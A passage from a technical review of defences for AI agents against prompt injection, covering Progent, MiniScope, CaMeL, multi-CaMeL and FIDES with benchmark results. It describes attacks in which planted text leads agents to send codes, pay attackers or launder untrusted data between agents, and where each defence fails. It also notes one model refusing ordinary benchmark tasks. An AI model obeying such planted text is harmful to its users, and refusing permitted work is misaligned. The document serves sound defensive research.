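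The counts do not measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, because ChainFuzzer's requests steered the agents into chains that its search had already marked as risky. Even so, the first drafts of these requests, which told the agent step by step what to do, produced the intended chain in only 27% of runs on a sample of 200 chains. Automatic revision raised this to 95%. Wu and colleagues do not report that the applications' maintainers confirmed the flaws or that real attackers used them.

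Collections of known attacks also can't establish how often attack chains occur. *AGATE* (2026) assembles 153 records of attack chains, 76 of them from incidents or earlier studies, but it mixes single steps with longer chains and has no matching count of harmless sessions. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to sample ordinary sessions and judge each one as a whole.

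## Rules on single tool calls and their arguments

A policy for one task can be much narrower than a policy for every possible request, so several systems create a separate policy for each task. The coarsest policies limit only which tools the agent may use, and finer ones also limit the arguments. On the usual benchmarks, argument rules stop most of the attacks that a list of allowed tools lets through. But most of those attacks depend on a call the user's task doesn't need, so they are a poor test of whether argument rules can stop harm from calls the task does need.

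### A list of tools for each task

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging group, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as emailing a security code to a stranger. Each test pairs a user task with an attacker goal from the same environment, which gives 629 cases. The attacker plants text in something the agent will read during the task. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because planted text might fool the judge too.

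A tool filter limits which tools an agent can use for a task. Before the agent reads any outside data, the model picks the tools it expects to need, and the agent loses access to the rest. If the user wants a summary of recent emails, the model can pick just the email reader, so a planted instruction to send an email fails. In tests on GPT-4o, attacks succeeded about half the time with no defence and 7.5% of the time with the filter. The filter did well because many of the user tasks only required reading data, while the attacker's goal required sending or changing something.

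The filter fails when the model can't choose tools in advance, because the result of one call determines what to do next. It also fails when the user's task already needs every tool the attack needs, which is true of 17% of the test cases. Paying a bill and paying a thief, for example, both take the payment tool. If attacks succeeded in half of those cases, a perfect filter would still let through

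0.17 × 0.5 ≈ 8.5%

of all attacks. This is a rough estimate, but the measured 7.5% is close to it, so choosing tools more carefully would probably have helped little. Debenedetti and colleagues add a weakness that their benchmark doesn't cover. In a long session, planted text could tell the agent to wait until the user asks for something that requires the right tools.

### Progent's rules on arguments

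Progent, a framework for controlling agents' permissions, uses rules that each allow or forbid one tool and can set conditions on the call's arguments. A condition can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list, or match text against a pattern. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Ordinary code checks each call, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same answer. After a block, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message that suggests trying something else.

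A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. The model has not yet seen anything an outsider could have written, so planted text can't affect this policy. But the request may not contain everything the policy needs. In Progent's example, a user asks an agent to deal with a to-do email, and the email leads to a summary on Slack.

The first policy doesn't include the tools for the summary, because nothing in the request called for them. Once the agent has read the email, the model proposes a second policy that adds them, which needs approval because it expands the agent's permissions. A third policy limits Slack messages to Alice, and it takes effect without approval because it narrows them. When the agent then tries to send an email, which the policy doesn't allow, Progent blocks the call and reminds the agent of the original task. The agent then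 finishes the summary. A tool filter would have had to either leave Slack out, which would make the task impossible, or allow messages to anyone.

The model has to read the email before it can write the second policy, and the email could contain planted text. Progent therefore has the model first decide, without seeing the call's result, whether the call might justify a new policy. The model reads the result and drafts the change only if the answer is yes, and Progent then compares the draft with the old policy.

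### How a solver tells a narrowing from an expansion

Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing of *P* if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

so that it allows nothing the old policy blocked. Leaving the policy unchanged also counts as a narrowing, and any other change is an expansion.

These sets can be too large to list, since a message may contain any text. Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that the new policy allows and the old one blocks. The change is an expansion if such arguments exist, and a narrowing if the solver proves that none do.

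Suppose the old rule allows payments of up to $100 to Ann or Bob:

| New rule | A payment that only the new rule allows | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $50, to Ann | None | Narrowing |
| Up to $50, to Ann, Bob or Carol | $50 to Carol | Expansion |
| Up to $120, to Ann | $120 to Ann | Expansion |

The last two rules are stricter than the old one in some respects, but each still allows a payment that was previously impossible.

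Only expansions need approval because a narrowing can't give an attacker a new call to use. If planted text tricks the model into proposing a narrowing, the worst result is that Progent blocks something the user wanted. Between approvals, the allowed calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same:

*A*(*P*₀) ⊇ *A*(*P*₁) ⊇ *A*(*P*₂) ⊇ …

Progent calls this monotonic confinement. It limits how a policy can change but does not ensure that the initial policy is good. An initial policy that lets the agent pay anyone any amount would satisfy it.

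### How well Progent worked

In Progent's tests, gpt-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, both ran the agents and wrote the policies. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% without Progent to 1.0% with it. With the first policy left unchanged, the rate fell to 2.5%.

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a second benchmark, with more than 400 tools and ten scenarios, such as finance and online shopping. Progent reduced attack success on ASB from 70.3% to 3.9%. Some current models resist planted text far better than gpt-4o did, so the attack success rates without Progent are out of date.

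In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. Confinement therefore contributed nothing to the 1.0%, which depended on how well gpt-4o wrote the policies. Progent offers four approval settings:

- approve every expansion,
- refuse every expansion,
- follow a rule for each tool, such as approving any that only reads trusted local data,
- ask a person.

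Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so asking a person about each one would cause few interruptions. The test of this setting assumed someone who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients or add an attacker's address to an approved list, so it did not show whether real users are that careful.

Earlier tests compared an earlier version of Progent with the tool filter in each of AgentDojo's environments. The utility figures come from runs without an attack.

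| Environment | Utility: no defence | Utility: tool filter | Utility: Progent | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: tool filter | Attack success: Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 87.5% | 81.3% | 87.5% | 45.8% | 15.3% | 2.8% |
| Slack | 95.2% | 71.4% | 90.5% | 80.0% | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 5.7% |
| Workspace | 70.0% | 55.0% | 67.5% | 28.8% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
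| **All** | **79.4%** | **66.0%** | **76.3%** | **41.2%** | **8.4%** | **2.2%** |

The filter reduced utility by about 13 percentage points, compared with 3 for Progent, and let through nearly four times as many attacks. Whether a call is harmful often depends on its arguments, and a rule that ignores them must either block a tool entirely or allow every call to it. The gap in attack success was largest in banking, where users' payments and attackers' payments go through the same tool.

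In the earlier tests, results also depended heavily on the model that wrote the policy. With gpt-4o, updating the policy during the task raised utility in the Slack environment from 61.9% to 90.5%, because the user's request often didn't reveal which tools the task would need. With several weaker models, including gpt-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, updates barely improved utility and let many more attacks succeed. These models may have treated planted text as part of the task and allowed the attacker's tools.

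Attackers who knew about Progent also raised their success rate in banking from 2.8% to 12.5% by planting text that asked for a looser policy. Progent again approved every expansion of the policy, some of which a careful person might have refused.

Almost all the time Progent adds to a task goes to writing and updating policies. An average task took 4.5 seconds without Progent and 13.25 seconds with it. Of the added time, policy updates took 7.2 seconds, writing the first policy took 1.55 seconds, and checking the calls took about 0.002 seconds.

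### MiniScope's groups of permissions

A rule for every argument gives a person a lot to review. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses coarser groups of tool calls that a user can approve together. It takes the groups from OAuth, a standard that lets an app use someone's account without learning the password. A service such as Gmail defines OAuth scopes, each of which lets an app call a particular set of functions. Gmail has 79 functions but only 10 scopes.

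MiniScope arranges scopes in a hierarchy, placing one scope below another if the second allows every function the first does and more. Scope names can be misleading. In Google Calendar, for example, the scope for reading events in general allows fewer functions than the one for reading only events the user owns.

When an agent submits its plan for a task, MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call in the plan. Let *x*ᵥ be 1 if it requests scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and let cost(*v*) be the number of functions the scope allows. MiniScope minimises

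Σᵥ cost(*v*) × *x*ᵥ

subject to the condition that at least one requested scope covers each planned call. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a worse answer. Suppose three calls each have their own scope of four functions, and a scope of six functions covers all three. Separate choices cost 12 and the single scope costs 6. Such overlaps are common: more than one branch of the hierarchy covers 24 of Google Calendar's 37 functions.

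The user can refuse a scope or approve it once, for the session, or permanently. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope prompts the user for permission to delete messages, and the user notices and refuses.

The same method can check whether existing products request more access than they need. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only read actions, which needed 32 functions, but it requested access to 50, including some that change or delete email. Zhu and colleagues found six such cases among the ChatGPT and Claude connectors they examined. They also had five language models choose scopes in place of the solver. On average, the models' choices allowed 1.03 to 2.19 times as many functions as the solver's, depending on the model and the type of task.

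In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope required confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the kind of user. One simulated user, played by a language model told to think about security, had to confirm a quarter as often as under a system that requires confirmation for individual functions. Because the users and requests were both artificial, the simulation shows how grouping reduces prompts but not how people would respond to them.

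Because MiniScope groups functions into scopes, it doesn't stop an attacker who stays inside an approved scope. Planted text can make the agent use another function from the same scope, or the same function with different arguments. A user who lets the agent send email therefore lets it send any email to anyone. A scope works much like an equivalence class in CFI. Permanent approvals also accumulate, so the policy loosens over time, as πCFI's does while a program runs. Zhu and colleagues chose coarse scopes because they expect people to stop reading the prompts if one appears for every recipient or file.

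### Budgets

Limits on single calls can't control a total. If a rule allows payments of up to $100, an agent can make fifty of them and spend $5,000 without breaking it. A cumulative budget closes this gap with the simplest kind of memory, a running total. If *s* is the amount spent so far and *B* is the limit, the policy allows a payment of *a* only if

*s* + *a* ≤ *B*

A rule that limits total spending to $500 blocks a sixth payment of $100, even though it is identical to the first five. The same kind of rule can limit the number of calls, retries or emails.

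Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, tested budgets as part of a series of increasingly strict policies. They replayed recorded sequences of tool calls rather than running a language model, added faults such as timeouts, and turned 20% of the eligible calls into misuse, such as deleting files outside the project folder.

| Policy | Injected misuse blocked | Tasks completed | Calls made, relative to the minimum |
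|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 35.6% | 3.8 times |
| Types of arguments checked | 0% | 35.6% | 3.3 times |
| Allowed and forbidden tools added | 0% | 35.6% | 3.3 times |
| Limits on argument values and budgets added | 59.7% | 13.3% | 1.7 times |
| Human approval and removal of secrets from output added | 68.1% | 6.7% | 1.4 times |

A list of permitted tools blocked nothing, probably because most of the misuse involved permitted tools with harmful arguments. The results don't show how much of the 59.7% came from budgets, since the policy that added budgets also added limits on argument values. Calls per task fell, which suggests that budgets cut off repeated retries. Checking types also blocked nothing, which is odd because the injected misuse included arguments of the wrong type, so the exact figures should be read with some caution.

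Very few tasks were completed under the strict policies, even though the policies blocked only 6.7% of legitimate calls. The test probably overstates how often agents would fail, because it used recorded sequences, which can't adapt when a call is blocked, as a language model often can by looking for another way to do the job.

A budget can limit harm that grows with repetition, such as spending or mass deletion. But its total doesn't depend on the order of the calls, so it can't express a rule such as "no outbound email after reading the salary file". An email full of salary figures also uses no more of an email quota than a harmless one.

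### Attacks that need a call outside the task

Many of AgentDojo's attacks are harmful compositions. To steal a security code, for example, the agent must find the message that contains it and then send the code to the attacker. Progent's tests allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task, so an agent could often complete the first step. Progent stops the theft at the second step if the user's task doesn't involve sending email or doesn't involve that recipient, so it doesn't need to detect that the two steps are dangerous together.

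Let *H* be the set of calls that an attack needs, and recall that *E*ₜ is the set of calls that some legitimate way of doing task *t* would make. A policy that allows exactly *E*ₜ stops the attack if

*H* ⊄ *E*ₜ

which means that at least one call in *H* lies outside the task. If every call in *H* belongs to *E*ₜ, the policy lets the whole attack through, and a stricter stateless policy would break some legitimate way of doing the task.

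Every attack on ASB falls into the first group because the attacker gives the agent new tools that no user task needs. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful when the agent uses all of these tools. In the earlier tests of Progent, a handwritten policy that allowed only trusted tools reduced attack success on ASB to zero. A complete list of trusted tools is therefore enough to stop these attacks, so the benchmark can't show whether argument rules add anything. The policies that gpt-4o wrote for those tests let through 7.3% of attacks, mostly because some of the attacker's tools had names and descriptions much like those of legitimate ones.

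AgentDojo is a better test of argument rules, because in 17% of its cases the attack needs only tools that the task already uses. Even in those cases, an argument often reveals the attack, such as a payment recipient who is a stranger when the user wanted to pay a known company. Attacks in which every argument also suits the task must therefore make up less than 17% of cases.

AgentDojo includes some attacks of that kind, but Progent excludes them from its latest tests. Two attacker goals in the travel environment involve steering the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. The agent searches and books as it normally would, so a rule based on what the task needs has nothing to block. Progent considers such attacks out of scope and unrealistic, since an attacker who controls a hotel's listing could simply change the listing, and even a person couldn't spot the attack. That is a fair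 reason to exclude them from a test of prompt injection, but it means the 1.0% doesn't cover the attacks most like a harmful composition made entirely of necessary steps.

AgentDyn, a newer benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), makes it harder to write a narrow policy at the start. Its tasks are longer, require more planning along the way and include useful instructions from third parties, much like those in the to-do email. An agent that ignored everything outsiders wrote would fail some of these tasks.

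### The same call with different data behind it

The salary report needs only calls that are part of the task, so a policy for that task has to allow them all. An argument rule can limit the email to the distribution list, but the user wanted to send it there.

An argument rule can check the text of the email, but not where the text came from. Suppose the email contains the sentence "Average pay rose by 4% last year". The agent might have found this in a published annual report or calculated it from the confidential spreadsheet. The tool, recipient and text are the same in both cases, so the policy receives the same call *c*. Since its answer depends only on *c*, it must allow both emails or block both. More detailed conditions on the arguments don't help, because the arguments are identical.

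Sometimes a tool call's arguments don't include the data that makes the call harmful. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to copy a settings file from another project and later to publish the new project on GitHub. If the file contains only a debugging option, this is harmless. If it contains a private access key, publishing the project leaks the key, and the researchers saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku. The publishing command can be the same in both cases.

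Adam and colleagues replayed both versions under several defences. A sandbox with one fixed policy allowed both, and could have stopped the leak only by cutting off network access altogether. Their own system, which sets a new policy just before each call, allowed the harmless version and stopped the leak, either by hiding the settings file or by blocking the network for that one call. But its policies came from an assumed source of correct policies that already knew the file was sensitive. The test shows that this knowledge is enough to separate the two cases, but not how a real system would obtain it.

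Progent's policy updates could sometimes supply this knowledge. After the agent reads a confidential file, the model could propose a narrower policy that forbids outbound email. Each policy would still apply to one call at a time, but the series of policies would reflect what the agent had read. However, the model might overlook the confidential file and leave email available. The solver would not catch this, because it checks only that a new policy allows nothing extra. Enforcing the rule without relying on the model's judgement would require a record of provenance.

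## Fixing the sequence of tool calls in advance

Progent limits which calls an agent may make, but the model still chooses each call after reading the results of earlier calls. An agent can instead commit to a plan before it reads anything an outsider could have written. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind built such an agent, CaMeL, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Planted text can't add a step to CaMeL's plan, but it can still change the data the steps use.

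### How CaMeL works

CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, ordinary software that runs a program line by line. The planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads untrusted content, such as emails and web pages, and extracts whatever the program needs. It has no tools, so planted text can make it give a wrong answer but can't make it send or delete anything. The planning model never sees those answers, because the program handles them as named variables.

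For the salary report, the program might look like this:

```
salaries   = read_file("salaries.xlsx")
benchmarks = fetch_page("industry benchmarks")
summary    = quarantined_model("Summarise these", salaries, benchmarks)
send_email(to="distribution list", body=summary)
```

Simon Willison proposed the division into two models in 2023, and his *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains what CaMeL adds to it. CaMeL's designers noticed that, even with this division, an attacker can change the data a plan uses. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address. Someone who can edit the notes can replace the address, and the agent will send the document to the wrong person while following its plan exactly.

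CaMeL's interpreter therefore tracks which values each variable came from. It attaches tags, called capabilities, that record a value's source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks those tags against a data policy. A policy could let the agent email trusted addresses freely but require it to ask the user before emailing any other address. In the salary program, `summary` inherits the restriction on `salaries`, so a policy can stop the email no matter how the quarantined model has reworded the figures.

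### Control-flow integrity for agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues define a control-flow plan as a program, written in advance, that determines which tools the agent calls and in what order, given what the tools return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it can't depart from a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

Let *F*ᵤ be the plan for request *u*, and let *d* be all the data that the tools return. The agent then makes the sequence of calls *F*ᵤ(*d*). Whatever an attacker plants, that sequence must belong to

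{*F*ᵤ(*d*) : *d* is any data the tools could return}

An attacker who controls part of *d* may be able to choose among these sequences but can't add one. A plan also fixes which steps may follow which, whereas fully precise static CFI checks each jump separately. But a model has to write a new plan for every request, and it may write a poor one.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call an agent CaMeL-secure under a data policy if it has control-flow integrity and checks every tool call against that policy. If the policy is empty, being CaMeL-secure is the same as having control-flow integrity.

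Fixing the plan in advance is enough to stop many attacks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, sorted the 144 pairs of user task and attack in AgentDojo's banking environment. In 97 of them, the attack needs a call that no plan for the user's task would include, such as a payment when the user only wants a summary of recent transactions. In the other 47, the plan could include every call the attack needs. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a bill with a hidden instruction to pay the attacker as well. An ordinary agent makes both payments, but an agent following a plan with one payment step can pay only once.

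### What a fixed plan still permits

The salary program leaks confidential data even without an attacker, because the leak is part of the plan. Control-flow integrity guarantees that the agent carries out those four steps and no others, so only a data policy can stop the email.

Attackers can exploit the same gap by changing the arguments. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker replaces the file's contents. This was one of only two attacks counted as successful in the CaMeL designers' own tests, and they consider it outside what CaMeL is meant to prevent. In the other, the agent only quoted some hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's automatic check mistook the quotation for a successful attack.

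Attacks designed to corrupt data succeed much more often. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* reports that 49.1% of 108 such attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and 23.1% succeeded against CaMeL with its normal data policies. None succeeded in CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks implicit flows, where data influences a program's choices without being copied. For example, a file's contents can determine which of two fixed messages a program sends, even though neither message includes text from the file.

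*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) rates CaMeL as fully enforcing data-flow integrity, but the 23.1% figure shows that this depends heavily on the setting.

Untrusted data can also determine which branch of a plan the agent takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. For example, a plan might include closing a cookie notice if one appears, so an advertisement that imitates a cookie notice can get the agent to click on it. That click may take the agent to the attacker's website, even though the agent followed its plan.

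Data policies are hard to write for these agents because the same click could log in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues instead tried comparing the screen with the web page's code and asking a second model to confirm what the first had seen, but some of their attacks got past both checks.

Even a well-chosen policy depends on the interpreter tracking data correctly. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter could miss an implicit flow when the program skipped a branch. Skipping the branch can reveal a secret, but the interpreter added restrictions only to variables that a branch changed. CaMeL also retries a failed program from outside the interpreter, so each attempt can reveal a little more of the secret through whether the policy blocked it.

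### What the data policies cost

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its data policies off and on. The utility figures come from runs without an attack:

| Model | Data policies | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

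The numbers of attacks differ because some runs did not finish. The utility figures are uncertain by about 20 to 25 percentage points either way because they come from only 16 different tasks, but the drop is large for both models.

The policies appear to cut CaMeL's utility by nearly half while stopping five of the 622 attacks in the test. Most of the 622 tried to give the agent new instructions, which the plan already blocks. The policies matter more against attacks on data, which this test mostly left out.

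CaMeL also had low utility in tests on all four AgentDojo environments. In *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL running on GPT-4.1 with its policies enabled completed 40.4% of tasks and let 0.4% of attacks through, while Progent completed 82.1% and let 5.4% through. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 29.9% of tasks and let no attacks through, while Progent completed 60.8% and let 3.8% through. In both comparisons, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks that Progent missed but completed about half as many tasks.

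The loss is large because ordinary tasks often use untrusted data in sensitive calls. An agent that pays a bill has to take the amount and the account number from the bill, and a strict policy forbids this. *SPA* (2026) measured the effect in another agent that plans first. Adding checks on data flow lowered utility from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks stopped about 53% of runs, typically because the plan passed a tool's untrusted output to a more sensitive tool.

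These tasks need an exception to the policy, because the user wants the data to go there. A more accurate interpreter would not help. Garby and colleagues built an agent that can authorise some of these flows while writing its plan, before it reads any outside data. Running on GPT-5.2 with its checks always on, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL trusts the user's request completely, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists as one of CaMeL's gaps. The gap matters more when the request comes from another agent. In many systems, a coordinating agent divides a job among specialised agents, each of which treats the coordinator's message as a request from its user.

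Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether such a system is secure if every agent in it runs CaMeL. They asked a coordinator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applicants. The coordinator directed two agents, one that queried the applicant database and one that sent messages. In the database, they planted an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

The database agent and the coordinator made the same plans whether or not the planted instruction was there, because neither planning model received the database's output. But the coordinator's program inserted the summary into its message to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole message as a trusted request and added an email to the outsider to its plan, so the attack succeeded even though every agent followed its own plan.

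The researchers call this boundary laundering because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. Here agents, rather than tool calls, combine to cause harm. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) had argued more generally that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system.

Protecting each agent separately still has some value. In another test, the attack had to make a database agent query private data that its plan did not include, and the attack failed in all five trials.

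Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the problem is not specific to their example. Their theorem covers systems arranged as a tree, in which each agent except the top one takes instructions from exactly one other. It treats an agent as one of the tools available to the agent above it, and it assumes that:

- the system has at least two agents,
- at least one tool returns untrusted data,
- for any agent and any of its tools, some request makes the agent call the tool and return the result,
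- for any two of an agent's tools, some request makes it call the first and then use the result in its call to the second.

Under these conditions, the system lacks control-flow integrity even if every agent in it has that property. Suppose an agent reads untrusted web pages. If it has another agent below it, some request will make it read a page and put the result in a message to that agent. Otherwise it has an agent above it, which can ask for a page, receive the contents and use them in its next message to the first agent. In both cases, an agent plans from text that an outsider could have written.

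The last two conditions are mild, since they only require agents to pass on results and act on them. But the theorem shows only that some request breaks the definition, not that most requests do or that a model that reads the planted text will obey it.

### A separate channel for data

The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. One is a plain-language instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads. The other is a set of named values, which that agent's program can use but its planning model never sees. For example, the coordinator would write "send the supplied text to Julie" and put the summary among the values.

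The interpreter enforces the split by rejecting any instruction that depends on a tool's output, which is enough to restore control-flow integrity. The coordinator's instructions depend only on trusted information, so the plans that the other agents make from them do too. Together, these plans form a single plan for the whole system. The interpreter also keeps the tags on values that pass between agents, so a data policy can apply across the system.

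To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialised agents under a coordinator. Their expanded set of 35 attacker goals gave 949 attack cases per model. Multi-CaMeL stopped every attack on every model, so the table leaves out its attack success rate.

| Model | Attack success: no CaMeL | Attack success: CaMeL on each agent | Utility: no CaMeL | Utility: CaMeL on each agent | Utility: multi-CaMeL |
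|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Fable 5's utility figures cover only 45 of the 97 tasks. It refused the others even when there was no attack, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

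On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% was about nine successes in 4,745 attempts, all by boundary laundering. This may understate the danger, because the benchmark's attacks were not designed to pass from one agent to the next. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating it as immune, because a large public competition produced successful attacks on every leading model it tested.

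None of these experiments used data policies. The researchers didn't need them to show that control-flow integrity can fail in a group of agents, and any particular policy would have been an arbitrary choice. The 0.0% is therefore little evidence about attacks that only change arguments. The utility figures also don't include the utility lost to data policies, which was severe in the banking tests. Multi-CaMeL has the same problem with skipped branches as the interpreter, but it avoids the leak through retries because it never retries.

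Stronger models lose much less utility. Multi-CaMeL reduced the number of tasks completed by about two thirds for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about a quarter for GPT-5.5, and 7% for Fable 5. Most of the loss came from CaMeL itself. The extra loss from multi-CaMeL was small for Fable 5 but 13 to 16 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The trend has exceptions. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, GPT-5.5's utility fell from 87.5% to 79.5% with multi-CaMeL, but Fable 5's fell from 88.4% to 67.9%.

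Stronger models probably do better because planning is hard when the model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. To make this workable, the researchers had to add a description of what each tool returns. Foerster and colleagues also found that the planner mattered most. When they kept the same planner and switched between three quite different models for operating the computer, the share of tasks completed within five attempts stayed between 65% and 68%.

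### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Better planning can't help when the next step depends on information that isn't in the request. Most failed tasks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests came from committing to a plan too early. In some, an agent needed an extra call that became obvious only after it saw an earlier result. In others, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates or machine and returned data for something similar, and the coordinator's program continued without detecting the substitution.

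*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. In all 60 of AgentDyn's own tasks, the agent must change its plan along the way, for instance when a checkout page requires the customer to log in first. CaMeL completed none of them on any of the four models in the main comparison. Without a defence, three of those models completed between 52% and 60%, and the fourth completed 10%. No attack on CaMeL succeeded either, but an agent that never finishes a task gives an attacker few opportunities.

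Li and colleagues chose only tasks of this kind, so CaMeL's score of zero doesn't show how often it would fail in everyday use. It does show that AgentDojo overstates how practical fixed plans are for open-ended work. Progent's rules are more flexible because it can update its policy during a task, but it still completed only 3% to 25% of the tasks.

Foerster and colleagues are more optimistic because they think many tasks that seem to need constant replanning are predictable enough for a planner to write a branch for each likely situation. Their plans for operating a computer averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. On tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without the defence, an agent with these plans succeeded only 28% of the time with one attempt and 57% with five. The higher figure assumes that something can pick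 out the successful attempt.

Adding branches also gives an attacker more paths to choose from. Garby and colleagues found an extreme case when they ran CaMeL without data policies on a task that asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The planning model had no access to the file's contents, so it wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool. This plan satisfies the definition of control-flow integrity because the planning model wrote it from the user's request alone. But whoever controlled the file could choose almost any sequence of calls, so for that task the fixed plan was no more precise than a list of approved tools. Two attacks succeeded this way.

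## Tracking data from one tool call to the next

Information-flow control labels data and restricts where labelled data may go. It can therefore distinguish an email that quotes a published pay figure from one that leaks the same figure from a confidential spreadsheet, which neither argument rules nor a fixed plan can do. CaMeL's data policies are one form of it, but a system can also track labels while the model chooses each call as it goes. The difficulty is that labels tend to spread to data that doesn't need them.

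### Labels for secrecy and trust

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft that gives each piece of data two labels. The confidentiality label records who may read the data. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, meaning that no outsider could have tampered with it. Both ideas are much older than language models. *SPA* traces the confidentiality label to a security model by Bell and LaPadula and the integrity label to one by Biba.

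When the agent combines data, FIDES combines the labels. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, then anything derived from both *x* and *y* has the readers

*R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

For integrity, one untrusted input makes the result untrusted.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, only people allowed to read both may read what it writes. That set is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the allowed readers would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

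Costa and colleagues build their policies from two rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the call and its arguments are all trusted.
- The agent may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data.

The second rule limits what planted text can leak but doesn't stop that text from making the agent do other damage, such as deleting a file. The first rule alone would let the agent email salary figures to anyone, as long as no outsider's text had influenced the agent.

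### Hiding data from the model

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a conversation a model used when it wrote a tool call. A cautious system therefore gives the whole conversation one label, which combines the strictest restrictions on anything in it. But then a single email from a stranger makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the agent can't take any consequential action for the rest of the task.

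FIDES avoids much of this by hiding data. If a tool returns something with a stricter label than the conversation has, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread, or ask a quarantined model to summarise it, much as in CaMeL. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES doesn't need a complete plan at the start and hides only data that would tighten the conversation's label. The model can also open a variable and accept the stricter label.

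Some tasks depend on what the hidden data contains. A user might ask the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model can answer yes or no, and FIDES records that the answer is limited to those two values. A policy can then allow such an answer from an untrusted email but block free text, because a single yes or no can't carry an instruction. The answer can still be false, so an attacker could cause an unwanted calendar event.

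The guarantee doesn't cover implicit flows, so someone who watches which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the confidential data that influenced those calls. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible change after the agent had read anything confidential.

### What FIDES cost in utility

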